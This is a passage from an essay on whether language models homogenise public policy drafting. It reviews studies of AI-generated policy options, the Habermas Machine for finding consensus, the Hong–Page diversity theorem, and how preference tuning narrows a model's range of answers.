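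This record suggests that human drafters are less independent than they seemed, and closer to the earlier example of a profession with a shared blind spot. But human copying has many sources. The model bills came from conservative, liberal and industry groups with opposing aims, and states that follow their neighbours or their party form several clusters, each of which can try something different. A single language model used in every state could merge those clusters, but it could also introduce a state to policies from outside its usual circle. In a blog post for the LSE (2015), Garrett and Jansa reported that on two issues state legislators drew their text from interest groups' model bills rather than from other states' experiments. A chatbot that summarised those experiments would have given legislators material they weren't using.

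### Policy Synth against a panel of experts

It is easier to test whether models can supply useful options than to test what officials would have thought of alone. One of the most detailed tests involved Policy Synth, a toolkit that automates a method of consulting experts. In the manual method, organisers gather specialists in two-hour online sessions and then spend three to six months turning their ideas into detailed recommendations. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Collective Intelligence* (Bjarnason, Gambrell and Lanthier-Welch, 2024) compared the software with expert sessions held for a philanthropic foundation on threats to American elections. The experts produced 14 recommendations on misuse of the legal system, such as baseless lawsuits against election offices, and 13 on election-related violence.

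The software searched the web for solutions to the same two problems and used language models to extract and rank them. It then ran 15 rounds of a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the better candidates and keeps the changes that score well. This left 65 solutions for each problem. GPT-4 compared every solution with every expert recommendation and estimated what percentage of the recommendation's core idea the solution included. Eight of the 14 legal recommendations and 10 of the 13 on violence had at least one solution that scored 100%.

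A lone official would gain a great deal from a list that covered most of what a panel of specialists had proposed, but the scoring was generous. One expert recommendation was to encourage professional bodies to discipline lawyers who bring malicious cases. GPT-4 counted a proposal to lobby for new laws against misuse of the legal system as a full match, though the two options would put different people in charge and have different chances of success. It also gave 80% to a digital platform for reporting threats when the experts had recommended funding civic engagement projects.

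The matches were also very uneven, and the long list of solutions kept repeating a few themes. Bjarnason and colleagues report 132 fully matching "solutions" for the legal problem, but there were only 65 solutions, so this must be a count of matching pairs. Four of the 14 recommendations account for 112 of those pairs. Two of the four were broad calls to involve stakeholders and communities, which almost any proposal could satisfy, but a third, to protect election offices from malicious lawsuits, accounted for 45 pairs. Six recommendations had no full match, and three of those concerned freedom-of-information requests. For one, a proposal to study the side effects of changing information laws, no solution covered more than half of it.

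A comparison like this measures how much of the experts' list the software reproduced, but it can't measure novelty. A model that gave only conventional answers could score very well, while a good idea that the experts had missed would add nothing to the score. The software also suggested some measures that weren't on the experts' lists, including a legal defence fund for officials, mental health support for election workers and location tags in mobile threat alerts, but nobody rated their quality. Since the software began with solutions it found online, these ideas may already have been known in the field, even if they were new to the panel. Bjarnason and colleagues describe the comparison as a pilot rather than a robust experiment, and plan to use human judges next time.

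### Social security in China

In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) took ten papers from a leading Chinese journal on social security and removed the policy recommendations. They gave the rest to OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, with web search turned off. Three human experts then ranked each model's recommendations against the original ones without being told which were which. DeepSeek-R1 came first for nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o came last for nine.

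For a paper on delivery riders, DeepSeek-R1 proposed specific contribution rates for low earners, cited a German scheme for small jobs, and suggested service stations where riders could enrol and claim benefits. The human researchers mentioned neither the stations nor incentives for staying insured, but they proposed longer minimum contribution periods for pensions, which DeepSeek-R1 left out. An official with both lists would have had more to choose from than with either alone, which is good evidence that models widen the options a drafter considers.

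The experts thought DeepSeek-R1 was weaker on cost, risk and likely resistance. Its answer in the riders example described the reforms as affordable and likely to meet little opposition, but gave little reason to believe either. GPT-4o's proposals were often vague, and its plan to expand elderly care did not account for a national shortage of three million care workers. Extra options are of limited help if officials then find that many of them are unaffordable.

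Some features of the study may have favoured DeepSeek-R1. Ke and colleagues used it to condense the researchers' paragraphs into bullet points, so that the format wouldn't reveal the author. A separate group checked that the bullet points kept the meaning, but they may have lost some of the reasoning that made the originals persuasive. The papers were also published in 2024, so some may have been in the training data of DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025. Both models are now well behind the best available, so GPT-4o's poor results are a weak guide to what officials would get today.

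The rankings measured the quality of the recommendations more than their range. Each model wrote one set per paper, so the study can't show whether ten ministries with similar problems would have received similar recommendations.

### Briefing notes and simulated stakeholders

Safaei and Longo (2024), in *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, tested whole briefing notes rather than lists of options. Some notes were written by software, some by people, and some by software and then edited by people. Two panels of retired senior public servants judged how useful the notes were, and only one panel knew that software was involved. The panels didn't find the unedited software notes useful, but their comments suggested that such notes might supplement an analyst's work. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the negative finding is probably out of date. The suggestion that models work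 better as a supplement is closer to the case for widening, which assumes that an official remains in charge of the brief.

In RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), John Hollywood describes a way to improve a model's first draft. The user asks a language model to play several stakeholders, each criticising a proposal from its own point of view and suggesting changes. The model accepts the changes that better satisfy the overall requirements, rewrites the proposal and repeats the process. Hollywood tried this on a strategy to reduce violent crime and judged the result much more detailed and closer to the evidence than the answer to a simple request. He thought such drafts were good enough only to start a discussion, but better for that than a blank page.

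This very small pilot didn't count options. The companion paper, RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025), presents the method as a way to approximately optimise a policy, which is a different goal from finding more policies. The method makes small improvements to an existing draft, much as Lindblom's administrator does. If the first draft on homelessness is about rent subsidies, the simulated tenants and landlords will probably produce a better subsidy scheme. They might raise concerns that a housing official would have missed, but those concerns come from the same model that wrote the draft, so real tenants could still have objections that never appear.

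None of these four projects compared what ordinary officials wrote with a model's help to what they would have written without it. The election and social security studies compared models with specialists, a harder standard than the hurried official in the case for widening. Since the models did fairly well against specialists, a hurried official would likely gain from using one, but this is an inference.

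### Longer lists in each city, fewer options across cities

The table below compares the gain for each official with the effect across ten cities. It assumes that any ideas officials contribute themselves differ from one another and from those on the model's list.

| How officials find options | Options each official considers | Different options across ten cities |
|---|---|---|
| All consider the same three | 3 | 3 |
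| Two standard options and one of their own | 3 | 12 |
| One model's list of ten | 10 | 10 |
| The model's list and one of their own | 11 | 20 |

If officials previously all considered the same three options, a shared model gives more options to each city and to the cities as a group. If each official used to add one unusual idea, the model more than triples the length of every list but reduces the number of different options across all cities from 12 to 10. The studies of copied bills suggest that many governments are closer to the first case than critics of shared models assume, but they can't settle the question, because a copied bill doesn't show what else its sponsor considered. Experiments on groups of writers come closer to answering it.

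In this example, individual cities and the group both do best when officials use the model's list and still add something themselves. The Institute for Government hopes for roughly that, but warns that models tend to give "standard" answers and rarely suggest anything radical unless the user pushes them. This is partly because people have written less about the newest work in a field, and partly because some of that writing came out after the model's training. Web search has since reduced the second problem, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which hospital targets managers are gaming, or which landlords take a rent subsidy and leave the heating broken.

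The think tank argues that officials could collect more of this knowledge if models did the routine reading and summarising. It cites interviews in which business leaders said AI assistants saved employees up to 20% of their time, or about a day a week. A housing official could spend that day in a shelter or with tenants and come back with an option that no model had suggested. There is no evidence yet that officials use the time this way, and a busy department might ask them for more briefs instead.

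Junior officials have traditionally built expertise by gathering evidence and turning it into advice, which is the work models now do fastest. An official who has never worked through the evidence on landlords will find it hard to see what the model's list has missed, or to know whom to ask. The Institute for Government suggests reserving some of these basic tasks for junior officials at first, while piloting alternatives such as apprenticeships under senior staff and early postings to frontline services.

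## The case that convergence suits public drafting

Once a mayor has chosen rent subsidies, inconsistent definitions in the ordinance cause trouble. If one clause counts a landlord's refusal to renew a lease as an eviction and another doesn't, tenants can't tell whether they qualify, and two caseworkers may decide the same application differently. A language model that defined "eviction" the same way every time would help the city avoid this.

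The case for convergence starts from the ordinary need for consistency. Governments owe similar treatment to people in similar circumstances. Tenants and landlords can plan more easily when a new ordinance uses terms that courts have already interpreted. Advice benefits from consistency too. If good trials have shown how rent subsidies affect evictions, a minister doesn't need five memos that each reopen the question.

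These are good reasons for sameness within one government, mostly late in drafting. They don't show that ten cities should start from the same list of options, since each could treat its own tenants consistently under a different scheme. The point about evidence applies more widely, because what works in one city often works in others, but only if the evidence is settled. If all the briefs repeat one model's summary, they all repeat its mistakes, and no dissenting memo prompts anyone to check.

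Governments also need text that opposed groups can accept, and agreeing on it can take a long time. In the United States, consultation on who should receive donated kidneys took 20 years to produce a formula, which doctors and patient groups widely praised, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. A model that found acceptable wording faster would be valuable, and there is experimental evidence that models can do this.

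### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write statements that a divided group can endorse, and named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a leading theorist of public deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to each other, and each question took about 15 minutes:

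1. Each member privately wrote an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model wrote many candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicted how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The system treated the predictions as ballots in a ranked-choice election, using a method that stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
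5. The members ranked the leading statements themselves and privately criticised the winner.
6. The machine wrote revised statements, and the members ranked those.

The Habermas Machine predicts each person's ranking separately and then holds a simulated election, whereas in ordinary preference tuning a reward model typically learns one scale for everybody. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the election did most to win endorsement. Copilot holds no such election when an official asks it for wording that tenants and landlords can both accept.

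Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They chose one member of each group at random to mediate and offered mediators a bonus for statements the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after a correction for length. The machine did modestly better than these amateur mediators on preference, and its advantage in speed was larger, since it took seconds and they took several minutes.

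The process also changed opinions. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read each other's opinions didn't converge. The AI may not fully explain the convergence, though, because an exploratory analysis found a similar effect when a human mediator's statement won.

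Such statements appear to reflect minority opinions as well as the majority's. Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings to place each opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". In groups that disagreed, the minority averaged 29% of members, and the first statements gave minority opinions an estimated weight of 0.29, equal to their share. After the critiques, the estimated weight rose to 0.36. Members' own opinions tended to move toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

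That is good evidence that the machine didn't ignore dissenters, but the measure captures only whether a text supports or opposes a policy. A statement could fairly balance support for and opposition to rent control and still omit a lone dissenter's proposal for a tenants' legal fund.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. On five of nine questions, they found some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, for example, while opinions on Brexit didn't move. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements caused these shifts. But people can agree that fewer people should be in prison and still disagree widely about whom to release, which a draft rule would have to specify.

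### Later tests of AI-written agreement

Ordinary models seem to treat minority opinions less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order of the opinions affected the summaries. The Habermas Machine's election and round of critiques may have prevented this problem, and a department would have to reproduce them to get the same benefit. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that optimising for endorsement by a very large group might produce "short, bland statements".

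*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues on that person's behalf in a group of agents. Another model, the Policy Writer, revises a draft policy during the discussion. The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, with each agent representing an invented person. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed.

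The researchers then gave the agents a fixed budget to divide among four priorities, and outcomes varied more. In 5,947 of these discussions, the final budget was closer to a person's own preference if that person's agent had instructions to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, perhaps because fewer speakers remained to change the draft. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. Telling an agent to argue logically rather than through personal stories made no detectable difference.

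A landlords' association that knew this could tell its agent to be long-winded and stubborn. A housing budget would then probably move towards the association's position, while the finished text would still look like a consensus.

Anthis and colleagues also tried the process with 746 Americans. On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 when people themselves joined a discussion with agents, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Participants rated being represented by an agent about as fair as taking part directly. The fairness ratings are encouraging, but someone in only one discussion could hardly notice the advantage of speaking last.

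### Agreement before disagreement

Tenants and landlords might both accept a statement that the city should "protect renters while keeping letting viable". That statement leaves out who would pay. If a model produces it before the two sides have argued, the mayor may think they agree and never learn that a subsidy would come out of the shelter budget.

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) makes a related objection to the Habermas Machine. The machine's design requires an agreed statement at the end, so a group can't conclude that its positions are irreconcilable. Habermas himself asked people to be open to agreement, but he accepted that deliberation could end without it, and he wanted decisions to stay open to challenge.

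The budget experiment gives this objection some support. Agents that agreed at once on open-ended text produced more varied results when they had to divide money. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) found something similar in more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 real disputes. When the parties were accommodating, they scored 75.5 for consensus but only 53.4 for satisfaction, which the study calls a surface-level consensus. Both experiments used models in place of people, and models may give way more easily than a tenant facing eviction.

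A Dutch civic association also rejected a computed consensus after trying Polis, an online platform that groups participants by how they vote on short statements, then identifies statements with broad support. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, reports that the association stopped using Polis after one trial because the "consensus" statements had no substantive connection to each other. Polis doesn't currently rely on language models, but its developers have experimented with them, and Connor expects the models to produce generic statements that give an illusion of agreement.

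Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that designers could prompt the machine to highlight disagreement instead. These are fair points about what the technology could do, but the machine as built selects statements that people are likely to rank highly, and a statement that mentioned cutting shelters would probably lose votes. A department that wants the trade-offs in its brief will have to ask for them.

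### The Hong–Page theorem

If agreement is so useful, why should governments want varied ideas at all? Lu Hong and Scott Page give the best-known mathematical answer in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004).

Their theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions. A function *V* gives each solution *x* a value, and one solution, *x*\*, is the best. A problem solver is a rule *φ* that takes a solution and returns either the same one or another. With one condition that critics later added, the assumptions are:

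- Everybody uses the same *V*, and no two solutions have the same value (the added condition).
- Problem solvers never make a solution worse, so *V*(*φ*(*x*)) ≥ *V*(*x*), and applying the same rule twice achieves no more than applying it once.
- Every problem solver fails to reach *x*\* from at least one starting point.
- For every solution other than *x*\*, some problem solver can improve it.
- One problem solver is the best on average.
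- Members of a group take turns until nobody can improve the solution further.
- The pool contains unlimited copies of each problem solver.

According to the theorem, with probability 1 there are numbers *N*₁ and *N*, with *N* at least as large as *N*₁, such that *N*₁ problem solvers drawn at random do better as a group than the *N*₁ individually best solvers from a random draw of *N*.

A small example, adapted from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows why. Two officials revise a rent subsidy scheme that has four possible versions:

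| Starting version | Value | Housing official turns it into | Health official turns it into |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | B | A |
| B | 50 | B | C |
| C | 75 | D | C |
| D | 100 | D | D |

The housing official does better on average than the health official, with a mean result of 75 against about 69. But two identical housing officials who start from version A get stuck at B. A housing official and a health official working together get from A to B, then C, and finally D.

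In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson (2014) objects that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. These assumptions guarantee that all the different problem solvers together will always find the best solution, and that copies of the best one sometimes won't. A large enough random group will almost certainly include every type, while the top members of a large enough pool will all be copies of one type. Thompson illustrates this with six types, comparing fifty problem solvers drawn at random with the best fifty out of 10,000. Employers can't clone job applicants, and people working together can divide a task, as ten people painting a house would by taking different walls.

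The point about clones is weaker for language models. Ten cities that send the same request to one model are much closer to using clones than ten cities that rely on their own officials, although random sampling makes the model's answers vary. Other assumptions fit policy badly. Tenants and landlords don't share a single *V*, and a real group can get stuck on a mediocre scheme that nobody present knows how to improve.

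Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, defend part of Hong and Page's original result. They note that an added condition about ties repairs the theorem, and that Hong and Page relied mainly on a computer simulation, in which agents look for the highest of 2,000 points arranged in a loop, each using three fixed step sizes. Thompson had found that groups chosen for maximum diversity did worse than typical random groups, and concluded that randomness explained the result. Grim and colleagues answer that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. When they reran the simulation, nine random agents reached an average height of 94.8 out of 100, compared with 92.5 for the nine best individuals, and won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

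But the heights in that simulation are random, so the best agents on one problem are just lucky and won't necessarily be good at the next. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar heights, skill carried over between problems and groups of experts typically won. Housing policy is probably closer to this version, since someone who understands rents in one city knows something useful about rents in another. Romaniega also finds that ability beats diversity under assumptions that exclude clones.

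The theorem therefore can't show that a more varied set of policy options is better. It does illustrate the smaller point that another copy of the same problem solver adds nothing where the first is stuck. An official who has run out of ideas will probably gain more from asking a competent colleague in another field than from asking the same chatbot again.

### Searching and committing

Much of the disagreement about convergence disappears if we separate searching for options from committing to one. During a search, an official can read an unusual idea in a few minutes and discard it if it's bad. After the city commits, caseworkers have to apply the rule and tenants have to live under it, so inconsistency harms them. The Hong–Page theorem is about searching, while the arguments from equal treatment and predictable rules are about committing.

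People write their own opinions before any model suggests anything, and the Habermas Machine is then used to find text they can agree on. An official who asks a chatbot for the initial list of options reverses that order, so the model can shape the options before anyone has contributed an idea. Evidence that the Habermas Machine writes acceptable statements is therefore not a reason to let a model decide what the statements will be about.

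The separation isn't always clean in practice. A definition of "homeless" that excludes people sleeping on friends' sofas rules out helping them, though it may look like a wording detail. Officials can also commit too early by treating a model's first well-organised answer as the shortlist.

Cities can each be consistent internally while differing from one another. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated agents that solve problems and learn from their neighbours. Mixing agents with different abilities worked best throughout, but grouping agents with the same knowledge worked better in the long run because it preserved variety across the network. By analogy, a city might settle on one approach to homelessness while its neighbours settle on others. A model that supplied the same knowledge to every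 city would reduce that variety, though findings from simulated agents may not apply to real housing departments.

### Which differences to preserve

Even during a search, some differences between briefs, such as which font they recommend, are of no use to a mayor. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that diversity means something only in a context, and that the people affected should help name the differences that matter. The paper's method scores each text on chosen features, finds the model's average, and measures how far individual texts depart from it.

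Rios-Sialer tried this on love stories about a nurse written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. Unless the opening specified otherwise, the model usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, more of the stories were about same-sex couples. Counting distinct words could easily have missed this pattern.

Nobody seems to have applied the method to policy briefs, but it would suit them. In briefs on homelessness, a city might score who pays, who has a legal duty to act, whether people must accept treatment before they get a home, and which groups are eligible. It could ignore layout and vocabulary, and it might want all the briefs to agree on the results of past trials.

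The choice of features is political. A housing department might care most about cost and speed, while tenants might care whether they can take a landlord to court. If the department chose the features alone and left out enforcement, ten briefs could score as diverse even though none proposed regulating landlords.

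## Whether preference tuning removes ideas or only varied wording

A department can score only the options that reach its briefs, whatever features it chooses to compare. Preference tuning could keep some options out, for example by making a model so likely to suggest rent subsidies that it almost never mentions landlord regulation. It could also make only the wording more uniform, which would leave the mayor with the same options.

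Mathematically, preference tuning can remove ideas or only variation in wording, depending on what the judges reward and which answers the model favoured before tuning. Researchers have run many experiments on this since 2023, but almost none used policy questions.

### What preference tuning optimises

Preference tuning starts from a reference model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. For a given request, π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives the answer y, π(y) is the same probability for the model in training, and r(y) is the reward model's score for that answer. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

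average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers that the model in training gives. It is zero if that model gives each answer as often as the reference model does, and it grows as the two move apart. Developers subtract it because a model trained on reward alone tends to drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

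The best possible result has a simple form:

π_tuned(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ideal tuning therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Direct preference optimisation is designed to produce the same result.

Suppose the reference model names one policy option whenever someone asks how to reduce homelessness, and β is 0.25:

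| Answer | Probability before | Reward | exp(reward/0.25) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidise rents | 0.5 | 1 | 54.6 | 0.92 |
| Build social housing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07 |
| Regulate landlords | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last column is each old probability multiplied by its factor and divided by 29.7, the sum of the three products. Landlord regulation falls from one answer in five to about one in 150, and the effective number of options falls from 2.8 to 1.4. The judges needn't have disliked landlord regulation much for this to happen. Reward models usually assume that when two answers' scores differ by 1, about 73% of judges prefer the higher-scoring one, so 27% of these judges would have chosen landlord regulation over subsidies.

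The penalty does preserve some variety. Leaving the model unchanged would score 0.65, the average reward of its old answers. Always answering "subsidise rents" would score 0.83, a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.17. The mixture in the table scores slightly higher, at 0.85. With β at 1, the three probabilities would be 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, while with β at 0.1, more than 99% of the answers would be "subsidise rents".

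The reward in this example depends on the idea, but it could depend on the wording instead. Suppose 60% of a model's answers propose subsidies and 40% propose landlord regulation, and half of each group are blunt and half polished. If judges give polished answers a reward of 1 and blunt ones 0, tuning with β at 0.25 raises the polished share from 50% to 98%. The split between subsidies and regulation stays at 60 to 40, so officials would still see both options, even though a measure of wording diversity would show a large loss.

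### When judges favour familiar text

Variety can shrink even if judges think all the options are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, which they call typicality bias. They represent it by splitting the reward into two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and α is how strongly judges favour typical text. The reference model's own probability stands in for typicality, because that model learned from a vast amount of ordinary writing. Putting this reward into the formula for the tuned model gives:

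π_tuned(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If the three homelessness options are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. With α/β equal to 1, tuning squares the reference model's probabilities and rescales them, so 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The first option gains only because it was already the most likely.

Under the formula, an idea without a standard name could also become less common because people word it in so many ways. Suppose subsidies and landlord regulation each start at 50% of answers, but the model always states subsidies in one stock phrase and regulation in any of ten equally likely phrases. Each phrase for regulation then has a probability of just 0.05. After squaring and rescaling, subsidies make up about 91% of answers and regulation 9%.

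*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. An answer one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. Tuning amplifies this preference. With β at 0.25, the formula raises that factor to the fourth power, so the more typical answer's relative odds of being generated grow four- to fivefold.

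The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65. They can't be used directly in the exponent, because the test used the average probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

Raters' apparent preference for familiar text may partly reflect good judgement rather than bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose is probably more predictable than muddled prose, so raters who wanted clarity would appear to prefer familiarity. The test also used whole answers to general requests, so it doesn't show that raters prefer familiar policy options when two answers are equally well written.

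### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a perfectly accurate reward model doesn't protect minority opinions. If 51% of judges prefer subsidies and 49% prefer regulating landlords, an accurate reward model scores subsidies only 0.04 higher. But without a penalty for drifting from its original behavior, the language model maximizes its reward by answering "subsidies" every time.

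When tuning penalizes departures from the reference model, the result depends on that model. With two possible answers and a penalty weight β of 1, the odds after tuning are the reference model's odds multiplied by the judges' odds. If the reference model proposes landlord regulation 10% of the time and 60% of judges prefer it, tuning raises its share to only 14%. An option that the reference model never gives stays at zero. A smaller β can exaggerate the majority's preference. If the two options start level and β is 0.25, a 60–40 split among judges becomes about 84–16.

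Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the tuned model practically ignores a minority preference. To look for the conditions that produce it in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, they generated two answers to each request and compared the probabilities. The reference model very often put nearly all the probability on one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

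The imbalance Xiao and colleagues found between the probabilities of different answers is weaker evidence about ideas than it first appears. A text's probability shrinks with every token, so a long answer can be far less likely than a short one, and they suspect that length explains much of the imbalance. A long and a short version of the same rent subsidy proposal could easily show it. Their theory is sound for whole answers, but the experiment can't show whether a model has lost an idea or only one way of phrasing it.

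Matching the judges' split in preferences also might not serve an official well. If 5% of judges prefer landlord regulation, a model that matched them would propose it in one of every twenty answers, and most officials would never see it. The judges who compare answers for AI companies also aren't a sample of a city's tenants.

### Colours, finches and politicians

The first experiments found a loss of variety but did not show what kind of variety was lost. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety, both among repeated answers to one request and across answers to different requests. Around the same time, Padmakumar and He found that people wrote essays with less varied content when they used a tuned model. The models in those studies are now several generations old.

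A task with almost no wording to vary helps isolate ideas. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, prompted models for the colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". People had done the same task twice in an earlier experiment, choosing from 88 colours. Someone who picks nearly the same colour both times, but a different one from most other people, has an association of their own. Murthy and colleagues therefore scored each group on how far the differences between individuals departed from the differences within one individual, and people scored 15.82.

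Murthy and colleagues had each model simulate 150 people, using invented personas, unrelated text or extra randomness to make the simulated people differ. No model came near the human score. Preference-tuned models scored about 0.5 lower than models without that tuning, a statistically clear but small difference.

In another task, the simulated people judged whether, for example, a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and made similar comparisons of American politicians. A statistical model estimated the probability that the group held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models had much lower probabilities, and preference tuning lowered them by about 0.08. Unlike real people, the models generally showed no more diversity about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate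 that this could be because developers pay particular attention to political topics.

Simulated people disagreed with each other at least as often as real people did, but their disagreements didn't form consistent groups. A similar problem could arise in policy drafting. If an official turns up a model's randomness and asks for ten briefs on homelessness, the briefs may all differ without reflecting ten ways of understanding the problem.

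Most of the comparison models had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so these tests come close to isolating the effect of preference tuning. The one raw base model gave too many invalid answers to use. A colour code leaves hardly any room for style, so the results are good evidence that preference tuning can narrow more than wording. They also suggest that it causes only a small part of the gap between models and people. But the models were small, with about seven billion parameters each, and in one pair, built on Google's Gemma, the preference-tuned model was more varied in some conditions.

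### Counting only usable answers

A base model might answer the homelessness question once with half a press release and once with a recipe, which are very different but equally useless. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore measured diversity only among outputs that met a quality threshold. They ran the programs that models wrote for programming tasks and used language models to judge ordinary prose.

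Preference-tuned models produced more distinct usable content than base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning, even though their vocabulary and sentence structure, or the equivalent in code, were less varied. The gain came entirely from more of their outputs being good enough to count. Those outputs were no more varied among themselves than the other models' usable outputs.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

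| 100 answers from each model | Usable answers | Different options among them | Usable answers per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Preference-tuned model | 90 | 15 | 6 |

An official who reads all 100 answers finds more options with the tuned model. But it takes three times as many usable answers from the tuned model as from the base model to find each new option. An official who stops after five or six usable answers might therefore see more variety from the base model, though they would have to sort through its unusable answers too.

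This is the best evidence that preference tuning mostly affects form. But it relies heavily on a good test of quality, and a program is much easier to check than a proposal to license landlords.

### Variety at each stage of training

Karouzos and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what disappears, because in their tests of Olmo 3 meaning narrowed while vocabulary stayed varied or even grew. They compared several versions of the model on 15 tasks, taking 16 answers to each request. The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance:

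| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out its reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Direct preference optimisation removed very little variety from the reasoning version. In the version that answers directly, it accounted for 23 of the 66 points lost, or about a third. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning version learned from just two other models and had little variety left by the time preference tuning began. When two candidate answers are nearly identical, a preference between them barely changes the model.

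The two versions aren't independent, however. The developers made the direct version by retraining the reasoning version on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored about 40% of the lost variety. Preference tuning then removed much of the restored variety. Both versions ended up with about the same amount of variety, so most of the loss may be attributed to whichever stage comes first, and preference tuning may not account for a fixed share.

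The last row shows that training with rewards doesn't have to destroy variety. Those models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with a reward mostly for passing checks and no penalty for moving away from the base model. They kept 93% of the base model's variety. But they were much less reliable than the reasoning version, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93%.

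The conflict with Shypula and colleagues comes partly from how diversity is measured. Embedding distance counts a base model's rambling as diversity, while a quality threshold excludes it. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only correct answers, on six tasks with checkable results. On a test of following precise formatting instructions, 83% of the loss of diversity remained, so most of it was real narrowing among good answers. The figure was 57% to 64% on maths, 38% on one programming test and under 10% on another. Shypula and colleagues relied on code for an important part of their study, and Karouzos and colleagues also found that much of the apparent loss on code came from the removal of errors.

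None of those six tasks resembles advice to a mayor. The closest material in the study is PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested social and political topics. On PRISM, the reasoning version lost 78% of the base model's variety in meaning, more than on most tasks. Its answers still contradicted each other fairly often, but Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the answers expressed different positions or were just inconsistent. The researchers also couldn't say which perspectives had disappeared.

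Convergence was also harmful when the most common answer was wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers gave worse results than taking a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconception. An official who asks a chatbot the same question several times and trusts the most common reply could be misled in the same way.

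### Sameness before preference tuning

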